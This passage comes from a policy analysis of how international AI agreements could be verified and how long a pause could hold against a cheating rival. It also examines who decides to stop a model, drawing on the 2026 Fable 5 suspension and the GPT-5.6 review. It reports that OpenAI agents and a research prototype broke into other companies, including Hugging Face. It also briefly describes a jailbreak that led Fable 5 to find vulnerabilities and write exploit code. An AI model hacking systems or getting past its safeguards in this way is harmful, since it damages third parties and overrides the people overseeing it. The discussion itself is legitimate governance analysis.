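Data centres keep logs of which jobs ran on which chips, and auditors can use them to check a company's claims. Scher and Thiergart (2024) call this *compute accounting* in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Inspectors can test a log entry by rerunning part of the job elsewhere and comparing the results. The owner then shows that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to complete a forbidden training run.

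Checking compliance within one country may not need any new technology. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, domestic enforcement could rely on the threat of legal action. Auditors could compare a company's computing logs with its electricity bills and chip purchases, much as they compare its accounts with its bank statements. They could also check a compute cap by sampling jobs, and a waiting period by searching the logs for uses of a new model.

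Rival countries would find this much harder to accept. To repeat a training job, inspectors need its code and data, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. Both countries would have to trust that the computers used for the repeat didn't leak them, which Scher and Thiergart say would be very hard to achieve.

An AI inspector might eventually solve part of the problem by reading a company's code and the requests sent to its models, telling human inspectors only whether it had found a breach, and then wiping its memory. This would be especially useful for waiting periods and research bans, where compliance depends on what people are trying to do. But both sides would have to trust the AI to be competent, honest and hard to trick, and nobody can yet give them good reason to.

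Inspectors could also make secret research less valuable even if they did not find it. Scher suggests that they check every training run on monitored chips for new, relevant methods. Someone who had secretly discovered a better method could then not use it at the largest data centres without revealing it.

### Counting chips

Inspectors could begin visiting data centres immediately, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart would start with chips instead of searching for secret buildings, because so few companies make advanced chips that governments can track each chip from the factory. A visit reveals a data centre's location and size, which may be military secrets, but it need not reveal any code.

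A hidden training run at the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP illustrates what inspectors might catch. If an H100 performs 10^15 useful operations a second during training, a run on *N* chips takes 10^24 / (*N* × 10^15 × 86,400) days, or about 11,600 / *N*. The table also assumes that each chip costs about $31,000 and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling.

| H100 chips | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Power | Cost of chips |
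|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 22 kilowatts | $500,000 |
| 128 | 90 days | 180 kilowatts | $4 million |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 1.4 megawatts | $31 million |

By comparison, a run of 10^27 FLOP, about the size of today's largest, would occupy 100,000 of these chips for nearly four months and draw as much electricity as more than 100,000 American homes. Power companies and chip sellers would have records of a site that large, and satellites could photograph it. A cluster of 128 chips uses about as much electricity as 150 homes, so inspectors couldn't expect to spot it from its power use or building.

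Inspectors would have a good chance of noticing if 128 of the 100,000 chips in a registered data centre were missing. Each randomly chosen serial number would have a 0.128% chance of belonging to a missing chip, so *n* checks would find at least one missing chip with probability 1 − (1 − 0.00128)^*n*. A thousand checks would succeed 72% of the time, and 2,300 checks, which a few inspectors could do in days, would succeed about 95% of the time.

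If the owner left the chips in place and mislabelled the run, the run would take up the same 0.128% of the data centre's computing over those 90 days. Inspectors would then need to examine a similar number of randomly chosen jobs, which is far more work than reading serial numbers and exposes far more secrets. Finding a small forbidden run this way is much harder than telling a 5% research share from a 10% one.

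Neither kind of sampling would help with chips that never entered the register. Inspectors would have to rely on sales records, intelligence, informants and searches of suspicious sites. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand such searches, called challenge inspections, but as of 2026 none had done so. Scher regards secret data centres as the most difficult challenge. They will become a greater danger once AI can do research by itself, because a secret project would then need only chips, not human experts whom inspectors could interview.

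### Devices on and inside chips

Serial numbers and cameras show that a chip is there, but not what it is doing. A meter attached to a data centre's equipment could record power use and help inspectors infer the type of work, without sending any code or data outside. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone would be reliable against a government determined to deceive inspectors. They think temporary access to the code would help inspectors learn what each kind of job looks like.

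Limits on the connections between chips are closer to ready. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, while a model that answers questions in text sends out very little. Inspectors could therefore divide a data centre into groups of chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between them. The groups could serve customers but couldn't efficiently train a model together. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could probably do this with minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors wouldn't need to see any code.

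A group of 128 chips, for example, could reach 10^24 FLOP in 90 days by itself, so the draft treaty would need smaller groups. A group of eight chips would take about four years.

Other devices would go inside the chips or beside them. A chip could prove roughly where it is by answering signals from servers around the world, since its replies can't travel faster than light. This would reveal little beyond the chip's general location, but someone who extracted its secret key could make it appear to be elsewhere. A secure processor next to each AI chip could do more, taking snapshots of the chip's memory and controlling which other chips it can connect to. The processor's enclosure could destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it.

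In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version of this processor in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. Progress has been slow. In 2026, IFP found that none of the verification technologies it examined was mature and that, by an optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world worked on them. An ideal test cluster might cost tens of millions of dollars, which would be a small sum for a government or any frontier company.

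IFP wants a contest in which each team would get a small cluster and sign mock agreements with the others. Teams could win prizes for cheating without getting caught, or for proving that another team had cheated. This seems a much better way to find weaknesses than waiting for a real treaty. There is a precedent in Project Vela, through which the US military's research agency developed ways to check that the Soviet Union was keeping the 1963 nuclear test ban.

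Inspectors could combine the six largely independent methods described in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* by Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025). One uses security features built into chips, two use separate devices attached to chips, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. If each method independently missed half of all breaches, all six together would miss fewer than 2%. But only the three that rely on people would work at a secret data centre, and on the same assumption they would together miss 12.5% of breaches there.

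### What parties can check today

The table assumes that auditors inside a country have legal powers, and that rival countries would let inspectors count chips but not read code.

| Promise | Within one country | Between rival countries |
|---|---|---|
| **No training run as large as today's largest** | Yes | Probably, with inspections and intelligence |
| **No training run above 10^24 FLOP** | At known data centres | Only if nearly all chips are on the register |
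| **A cap on research compute** | Yes, by sampling records | Not yet |
| **A waiting period** | Mostly, with evaluators who can read the logs | No |
| **No restricted research** | Partly, at known companies | No |

Experts disagree about how much the gaps in the second column matter. Ben Harack and colleagues concluded in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that countries could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology. Scher and Thiergart also think many agreements are feasible, because inspectors who can go anywhere need fewer sophisticated devices. But they assume very strong political will, and neither the United States nor China has yet offered to let the other's inspectors into its data centres.

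Compliance with a national law is much easier to check. Auditors could check the main limits in SB 27 with existing tools, so the 18 months it allows without independent verification are its drafters' choice, which legislators could reverse. Companies that slowed down voluntarily could use the same auditors, but only as long as every company gave them access.

An agreement between the United States and China would have to be cruder. Inspectors can confirm that a data centre is switched off far more easily than that it is doing only permitted work. IFP warns that, without better technology, "pacing" could therefore become a euphemism for pausing. Governments that want to slow AI development without pausing it have a strong reason to fund verification research now.

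Bans that inspectors can't fully check may still have large effects. Most companies and researchers obey the law, and investors avoid illegal projects. Scher informally guesses that a criminal ban would cut total effort on frontier AI research to 1–10% of its earlier level. That would slow AI development greatly, but if two governments agreed to such a ban, neither could be sure that the remaining work wasn't happening in the other's secret laboratories.

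## How long a pause can hold when a rival might cheat

A country can agree to a pause without being certain that its rival won't cheat, as long as it would have enough time to discover a secret advance and respond before the rival got decisively ahead. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calls this time the *response window*. In the paper's main example, the window shrinks every month even if both countries comply, and after about 19 months, the monitoring needed to prevent cheating costs more than the agreement is worth.

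### Catching up with a leader that has stopped

Gan's model has two countries. The leader has the most capable models, and the follower is six months behind. The follower improves through its own research and through *diffusion*, which means learning from the leader, for example by copying its methods. In slightly simplified notation, the follower's speed is:

d*B*/d*t* = *a* × e^(*gt*) × *φ*(*B*) + *δ* × (*L* − *B*)

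*B* is the follower's capability, *L* is the leader's, and *t* is time in months. The first term is the follower's own research. It starts at speed *a* and grows at rate *g* as the country installs more compute, and the factor *φ* rises as the follower's models get better at helping with research. The second term is diffusion, which closes a fixed share *δ* of the gap each month and stops if the follower takes the lead.

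A leader that halts stays ahead for longer than its lead suggests, because the follower has less to copy as the gap closes. Suppose the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, and *u* is the ratio of its progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research when the leader halts. The follower then needs (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) / *u* times the original lead to catch up. If diffusion provides 80% of its progress at that point, *u* is 4 and catching up takes about twice the lead, so a six-month lead lasts about 12 months.

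Gan took the six and 12 months from AI Futures Project estimates rather than measuring them. The project puts the American lead at four to eight months and thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan worked backwards from those figures and calculated that diffusion would have to supply 81% of the follower's progress at first.

### What keeps both countries honest

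In the earlier game between two companies, a fine discouraged cheating. No court can fine the United States or China, so in Gan's version a country that discovers cheating simply starts racing again. Before the cost of monitoring, each country's payoffs are:

- 3.2 for advancing secretly while the other country waits
- 2.5 if both pause
- 1.0 if both race
- 0.6 for waiting while the other country advances

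Racing is better than waiting once the other side has cheated, so the threat to restart is believable.

Suppose inspectors would discover a breach at an average rate of *m* per month. Over a response window of *w* months, they would miss it with probability e^(−*mw*). A cheater gets 3.2 if inspectors miss the breach and 1.0 if they discover it, for an average of 1 + 2.2 × e^(−*mw*). Cheating is no better than pausing, which yields 2.5, if *mw* is at least ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383. The minimum detection rate is therefore 0.383/*w* per month, so halving the window doubles it.

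The countries will only pay so much for monitoring. Pausing together is worth 1.5 more to each of them than racing, and Gan assumes that each unit of *m* costs each country 27. Neither will accept an *m* above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Cooperation is possible only if deterring a secret advance costs no more than either country gains by cooperating:

0.383/*w* ≤ 1.5/27

The window must therefore be at least 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. Even if it is longer, the countries might still race, because each would race if it expected the other to.

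Deterrence in this sense is quite weak. At the start of the pause, when the window is 12 months, inspectors need only a 32% chance of catching a cheater in time to deter cheating, so a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Even with the most monitoring the countries would pay for, inspectors would have only a 49% chance of catching a breach within 12 months. That might deter a government that weighs the odds as Gan assumes, but not one that is reckless or desperate.

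### Why the window shrinks

During a pause, neither country's models improve, so the gap between them stays the same. But both countries keep building data centres. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, and that research goes twice as fast with four times the compute. Two years into the pause, a follower that began to cheat could do its own research four times as fast as it could when the pause began.

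The time a rival would need to catch the halted leader falls from 12 months to 8.61 after one year and 5.74 after two, passing the critical level of 6.89 months at month 18.9. By month 24, a country that paid for enough monitoring would get a payoff of 0.70 from cooperating, compared with 1.0 from racing.

Inspections that are fast enough when the treaty begins can therefore become too slow. If inspectors took ten months to discover a breach, they would find one that began at the start of the pause before the follower got ahead, but not one that began at month 12.

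Gan varies the assumptions to see how long cooperation could last:

| Change to the main example | Cooperation can last until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't start |
| Both countries do the same safety research | Month 25.5 |
| Restarting takes one month | Month 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | Month 10.9 |
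| Compute doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |

Gan assumes that, without matched safety research, the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. A verified promise to match the leader would make the pause safer, and so more valuable to both countries, without helping a cheater to advance. The promise would still help even if checking the safety research made monitoring up to 27% more expensive.

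The delay before restarting matters when negotiators write the exit rules. Finke recommends four months' notice for leaving a treaty. If a country had to wait that long before responding to a proven breach, Gan's agreement would last only until about month 4. The 12 months' notice in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would take up the entire window on the first day. A treaty should let countries restart quickly after a serious breach, even if leaving for other reasons takes longer.

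### Plan A's five-year pause

The pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A would last 60 months, more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's main example. Matched safety research would cover less than half of those 60 months.

The date for cheaper monitoring, month 31.8, depends on the 36-month length of the pause in Gan's example. After that date, the pause would end before a cheater could catch up, so the game no longer applies. For a five-year pause, the same equation gives a limit of about month 37 with monitoring at half the cost. Monitoring would have to cost about a sixth of what Gan assumes to keep cooperation worthwhile until a cheater no longer had time to catch up.

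Plan A also differs from the example in ways that could make cheating easier. Its two countries would raise their models' capabilities together, so they might enter the pause as near equals. A secret advance would then put the cheater ahead immediately, and the outcome would depend on how big a lead is decisive. Gan finds that cooperation could last until month 12.4 if a decisive lead took 12 months of full-speed progress. If it took only six months, no agreement would be possible at the assumed monitoring cost.

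Plan A, however, would put the supply of new chips under joint control. In Gan's equation, the window shrinks only because compute grows, so a freeze on new AI chips would stop it from shrinking, and a tight cap on production would at least slow the shrinking. Kokotajlo worries that compute built up during an agreement would speed up any race after a collapse. According to Gan's result, the build-up also makes a collapse more likely. A chip cap, like the draft treaty's compute ceiling, would also need limits on research to keep working.

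### Slowing down alone

Whoever is ahead could also slow down without an agreement. The AI Futures Project thinks this could gain at most a year or so, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades. It also argues that American restraint would slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

Gan's equation includes this effect, since diffusion weakens when the leader slows down. But some domestic rules make the world less safe if the follower keeps racing. The table shows the chance of a global catastrophe under several policies. The first column of results assumes that the danger ends once either country has AI that outperforms the best human scientists in every field, perhaps because that country can then protect everyone. The second assumes that the danger continues until both countries have such AI.

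| What the leader does while the follower races | Danger ends when one country finishes | Danger continues until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Uses 5% of compute for capability research and 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Keeps new models out of research for a waiting period | 87% | 97% |
| Keeps to a monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |

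If Gan ignores the follower, the waiting period lowers the danger from the leader's own models from 75% to 68%, and the risk ceiling lowers it to 65%. But both rules cause most of their delay late, when models are already very capable. By then the follower's research has sped up, and it can catch up with the leader while taking fewer precautions. A limit on the share of compute used for research spreads the delay more evenly.

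The AI Futures Project's reasons for preferring late delay are strongest when the rival slows down too. If China kept racing, Gan's results would favour the compute cap in California's SB 27 over its waiting period, especially if the regulator also required more safety research.

The leader in Gan's simulation follows the same rule whatever happens abroad. The AI Futures Project would have the United States speed up if Chinese dominance became imminent, and would relax the risk ceiling if China accelerated. It also hopes that China would adopt similar rules for its own safety. A flexible policy should do better than the fixed ceiling in the table, but it would give companies a strong incentive to exaggerate Chinese progress.

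A leader can also put too little compute into research. It needs to keep about 0.86% of its compute on research to be sure of staying ahead of a racing follower indefinitely.

Better security would let the leader pause for longer. If it halved the rate of diffusion, the follower would need 14.9 months instead of 12 to catch a halted leader. A leader that used the extra time to extend its pause could cut the risk of catastrophe from 29% to 18%. This supports the AI Futures Project's suggestion that companies use a slowdown to protect their models from theft.

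An agreement makes little difference to a short pause. In the simulation, a 12-month pause leaves a 27% risk of catastrophe if both countries take part, compared with 29% if only the leader does. But a joint pause can last longer, and at 24 months the risk falls to 7%. If the danger continues until both countries finish, however, a 24-month joint pause still leaves a 79% risk, and governments would also need to agree on what happens after the pause.

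### What the dates depend on

Gan says month 18.9 is an illustration, not a forecast. There is no evidence for the values the two governments place on survival or on controlling AI, and small changes to them greatly affect the result. The main example gives each country half the control if they race. If the leader expected 55%, the follower would gain less from cooperating, and cooperation would last only until month 10.8. At 60%, it would last until month 2.9.

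A higher chance of catastrophe can make a pause harder to hold. The payoffs assume a 40% chance if both countries race, but in the simulation it is 80%. When the simulated risks replace the assumed ones, racing is so dangerous that a leader who caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting. The follower would know this, so the threat to restart would not deter it until after 6.1 months, when safety research has made a race more survivable. Cooperation then lasts only until month 10.4. A government that is very afraid of a race may therefore need another way to punish cheating, such as trade sanctions.

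Gan also assumes that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes a leader that waits the full 36 months. But the leader restarts with far more compute and still reaches top-expert AI first, at month 39.6. If only reaching top-expert AI first mattered, the follower would have little reason to cheat. The assumption makes more sense if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example in a cyberattack.

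Another pessimistic assumption is that a cheater can secretly run its whole normal research programme. If inspectors kept track of registered chips, the cheater would have only its hidden chips to use. That could lengthen the window a lot, because in Gan's equation a follower that does no research of its own never quite catches a halted leader, however much it copies.

Other omissions make the result too optimistic. Inspectors in the model never raise a false alarm, although a mistaken accusation could restart the race. The model also counts the resources that monitoring uses but not the security risk it creates. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can also expose a country to attack. If that danger made each unit of monitoring about 75% more burdensome, the agreement could not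 start. Technology that lets inspectors check data centres without learning their secrets would reduce this danger and make detection more likely.

### The American lead in late 2026

A follower that gets most of its progress from diffusion takes about twice as long to catch up as the length of the leader's lead. The critical window of 6.89 months therefore requires a lead of roughly three and a half months when the pause begins. Some recent measurements of the lead are longer than that, and others are shorter.

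The shortest estimate of the lead comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which compared models that anyone can download with the best proprietary ones. On December 3, the leading downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. With a lead that short, the follower would catch up in about six months, and Gan's agreement could start only if monitoring were cheaper than in the main example.

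The American lead is probably longer than 93 days, which would give an agreement more time. On the research group Epoch AI's index of general capability, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, estimated in April 2026 that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. The gap also depends on the test used. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

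How much of China's progress comes from diffusion rather than its own research is even less certain. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) points out in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that Kimi K3.1 Pro improved on its predecessor after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. One model can't settle the question, and Chinese developers can still learn from published research. But if they depend on American work less than Gan assumes, they would catch up sooner with a leader that had paused.

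Measurements of compute also suggest that the follower may be stronger than in Gan's example, where its own research is only as fast as 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If the two countries' research compute had the same ratio, cooperation would last only until about month 8 by Gan's figures, though two data centres are a weak basis for comparing two countries.

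Chip production gives a broader comparison. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That ratio would put the limit between months 8 and 19. The ratio for China as a whole could be higher, because Chinese companies also use chips from other makers.

Electricity is a much poorer guide to research compute. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China and 56 in the United States. If the two countries' research compute were in that ratio, Gan's agreement could never start. But the figures include data centres that do no AI work, and Huawei's chips do less computing per unit of electricity.

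American export controls lengthen the window by keeping China from buying the machines that make the densest chips. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind Nvidia until 2030. Huawei now produces a twenty-fifth as much as Nvidia, so staying four years behind means growing its output about 25-fold in four years, or slightly more than doubling it each year. Gan assumes compute quadruples each year. With the slower growth and the rest of the main example unchanged, cooperation could last nearly three years in a long enough pause.

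## Who decides to stop a model

Limits on compute or research apply to every large developer in the same way. But sometimes somebody has to stop one model, perhaps within hours and before the facts are clear. American companies and officials did this several times in the summer of 2026, with almost no rules about who should decide or how.

### Four ways to stop a model

Stopping a model can mean halting its training, barring its developer from using it internally, blocking its release to customers, or withdrawing it after release. All four happened in the United States within about two months.

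| Decision | Example from 2026 | Who decided | What could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Halt training** | OpenAI paused training after its agents hacked other companies | The company | Use of existing models |
| **Bar internal use** | OpenAI shut down a research prototype involved in the hacking | The company | Work with every other model |
| **Block release** | OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a few approved customers | The company, at the government's request | Internal use and further training |
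| **Withdraw a released model** | Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The government, by an order to the company | Training, and internal use by American staff |

Halting a training run disrupts fewer people than withdrawing a released model, which businesses may already depend on. But it means guessing what the finished model could do, rather than seeing what people have done with it after release. Nobody can withdraw a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights anyone can download, because the copies are on other people's computers.

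A rule that restricts only a model's release does not stop its developer from using it to automate AI research. If a government blocks a release for six months, the developer can still have thousands of copies of the model write code and run experiments for its successor, including on the chips that would have served customers. The block might therefore speed up the research slightly, while outsiders learn less about what the model can do.

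Some models never reach customers. Nolan reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype both took part in the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI said it had never intended to release the prototype, so no release rule would have applied to it. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it, but only after it had broken into Hugging Face. Several outside experts thought the incident might have reached the "critical" level of risk at which OpenAI had pledged to pause development. By late July, OpenAI had not confirmed whether the incident had reached that level.

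### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners, who used it to defend software. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, the company received a Commerce Department order barring foreign nationals inside and outside the United States from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

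The Commerce Department cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a *jailbreak*, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, but it had received only verbal evidence. The officials' information came from a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. The researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

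*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two sides' differing accounts. David Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and called the order a last resort.

Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that no developer can yet make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so a government that recalled models over such narrow findings would essentially halt all new releases. It did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe models, but wanted that power to come from a statute, with a transparent and fair process based on technical facts.

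Later tests supported Anthropic on the technical point, although the company ran them itself and was testing its own product. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested could write the same exploit code. One of the eight was Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, so an attacker could have done everything in the Amazon report without Fable 5. Still, officials had some reason to worry about jailbreaks that nobody had found yet, because Fable 5 had the capabilities of Mythos 5 beneath its safeguards. That made a short suspension easier to defend than keeping the reasons for it secret.

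Before the government lifted the order, Anthropic trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

On June 26, the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because officials could vet its users. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days, and access to Fable 5 began returning on July 1.

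Anthropic had to offer more than a classifier to get Commerce to drop the licence requirement. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company promised to look for and address security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also offered the government earlier access to new models and computing power for tests. Bove points out that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that open conflict with the administration could have interfered with the sale. Officials may therefore have won concessions that the jailbreak alone would not have justified.

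Neither side had an agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before a government acts. Anthropic has since proposed one, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on four points:

- how much it adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how easily someone could turn it into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

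The Amazon technique would have scored very low on the first point, according to Anthropic's tests. Governments should be careful about adopting a scale written by companies they may need to stop. But even a lenient public standard would have required officials to explain why they thought this jailbreak was serious.

### Whether using a model is an export

The order was the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a certain export. The letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Commerce had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

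Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the two provisions Commerce cited. The first controls exports for military intelligence use in countries such as Russia and China. The order, however, covered foreigners from every country and named no military use. The second provision lets agencies set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

Neither provision helps the government unless using a model counts as exporting it. US rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country (a *deemed export*). This probably covers a foreign employee who handles a model's weights. But a customer only sends a question over the internet and receives an answer. Commerce has treated cloud computing, which works in much the same way, as a service outside these rules. In January 2026, the House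 of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law didn't cover it.

The government's best argument is that distillation lets foreign companies extract part of the technology from a model's answers. But the same rules don't treat giving a foreigner a finished program as a deemed export, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory, in which certain answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, are controlled technology. That would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify blocking every use of the model only if the safeguards didn't work, which was in dispute.

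The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23. A week later Commerce lifted the order, which had already had its full effect. A developer facing heavy penalties will usually obey an order before contesting it, so a government can stop a model for weeks on a doubtful legal basis.

### The delayed release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small set of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials acted because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

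The limited release began on June 26. OpenAI sent the government the names of customers, and officials gave feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). OpenAI's own policy would have allowed a wider launch, but the government was more cautious, and OpenAI went along with it. The company had judged that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, was below its "critical" threshold for cyberattacks, because in tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers the model found the beginnings of an exploit but didn't produce a working one.

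OpenAI said it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request, before a broader release within weeks. It had begun working with officials before the order against Anthropic, but the government had just taken its main competitor's best models offline, so it had good reason not to refuse. Altman told employees that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model".

OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. Altman says in Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) that the company made "many changes" after discussions with the administration, and he praises the government's technical ability. The review may therefore have made the model safer. It was also much less disruptive than the Fable 5 order, because few customers had yet received the model or built anything on it.

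The process was no more transparent, though. Roytburg and Nolan cite Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who argues that the United States has had an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules since Mythos. Critics warned that a company the government turned down would have no published criteria to meet and nobody to appeal to. Limiting GPT-5.6 Sol's customers also did nothing about what the model might do inside OpenAI, and it was one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face.

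### What each decider knows and wants

Anyone who can stop a model can make two mistakes: stopping a safe one or missing a dangerous one. Suppose the first mistake costs *C*, the second costs *H*, and the chance that the model is dangerous is *p*. Stopping it costs (1 − *p*) × *C* on average, and letting it continue costs *p* × *H*. Stopping is therefore better when:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

If a needless stop costs $1 billion and a disaster costs $100 billion, society should stop the model once the chance of a disaster, *p*, is above about 1%. But whoever makes the decision may bear a larger share of one cost than of the other. A company loses the whole $1 billion from a needless stop but might be able to pay only $5 billion of the damage from a disaster, so on financial grounds it would wait until *p* reached 17%. An official who would get all the blame for a disaster but only a tenth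 of the blame for lost business would stop the model at 0.1%.

These numbers are only illustrative, but they help to explain the last column of the table.

| Decider | Speed | Information | Incentives | Appeal | Likelier error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Company executives** | Minutes to hours | The best | Revenue and staying ahead, but also reputation | To the board | Missing a dangerous model |
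| **Board or trust** | Days | Mostly what executives provide | Legal duties and pressure from investors | Shareholders or courts | Missing a dangerous model |
| **Outside evaluator** | Days to weeks | Good with employee-like access | Reputation for independence, and a wish to keep access | Whoever hired or authorised it | Missing a dangerous model, if the company can remove it |
| **Regulator** | Hours in an emergency, otherwise months | Company reports and its own tests | Fear of blame, and political pressure | Agency review, then a court | Stopping a safe model in an emergency |
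| **Court** | Days for a temporary order, otherwise months or years | What the parties present | Little stake in the outcome | Higher courts | Missing a dangerous model |
| **International body** | Weeks to months | Reports from inspectors and states | The interests of its members | Usually only negotiation | Missing a dangerous model |
| **States with keys** | Minutes to days | Their own intelligence | Safety, but also rivalry | Negotiation | Stopping a safe model |

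Executives are in the best position to stop a training run or an internal use, because they may be the only people who know about it. They should keep that power whatever a government does. But they have a conflict of interest when stopping would be expensive. Anthropic's executives believed that Fable 5 was safe enough, and the tests suggest they were right, but they also had a very strong business reason to believe it.

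A board has the formal power to overrule executives. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and within five days he had a deal to return and most of the directors were leaving. Directors who stopped a valuable model might face a similar revolt. Anthropic set up a trust to choose a majority of its board, and the trust's members have no financial stake in the company. That could make directors more willing to stop a model, but they would still learn about danger mainly from the executives they were supposed to oversee.

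Embedded evaluators could give a board or regulator better information, but they have no power to stop a model themselves. If a law gave them a veto, employees might be less open with them, since an awkward remark could end a project after months of work. It would probably be better for a regulator to make the decision based on the evaluators' reports.

The regulator also needs enough staff to reach a decision. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed US framework that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation wasn't finished by a deadline. Models could therefore be released before an understaffed agency had finished evaluating them. New medicines can't be sold until they are approved, and under that rule a slow agency would keep safe products off the market.

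Regulators also miss real dangers. They can trust a company too much until an accident happens, then become very cautious. Amodei wants AI regulation to resemble aviation regulation, but the US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety assessment of the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people. The agency grounded the plane on March 13, 2019, three days after the second crash and after China and the European Union had done so. It kept the plane grounded for 20 months.

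Courts are slower and know less about AI, but they are useful for reviewing other people's decisions. A judge can demand the evidence that Commerce left out of its letter. Courts are poorly suited to making the first decision, because whoever wants to stop a model normally has to prove the case, and the developer has most of the evidence.

An international body would have to satisfy governments that disagree about what counts as dangerous. Finke considers a council of experts that would decide when to relax a treaty's limits. One country might care most about unemployment and another about losing control of AI, and each might be more or less cautious than the council. Finke suggests the council could instead judge whether researchers had solved a list of technical problems that the countries had agreed on beforehand. That would make its decisions more predictable, but the list might leave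 out the problem that turned out to matter.

### Keys to each other's systems

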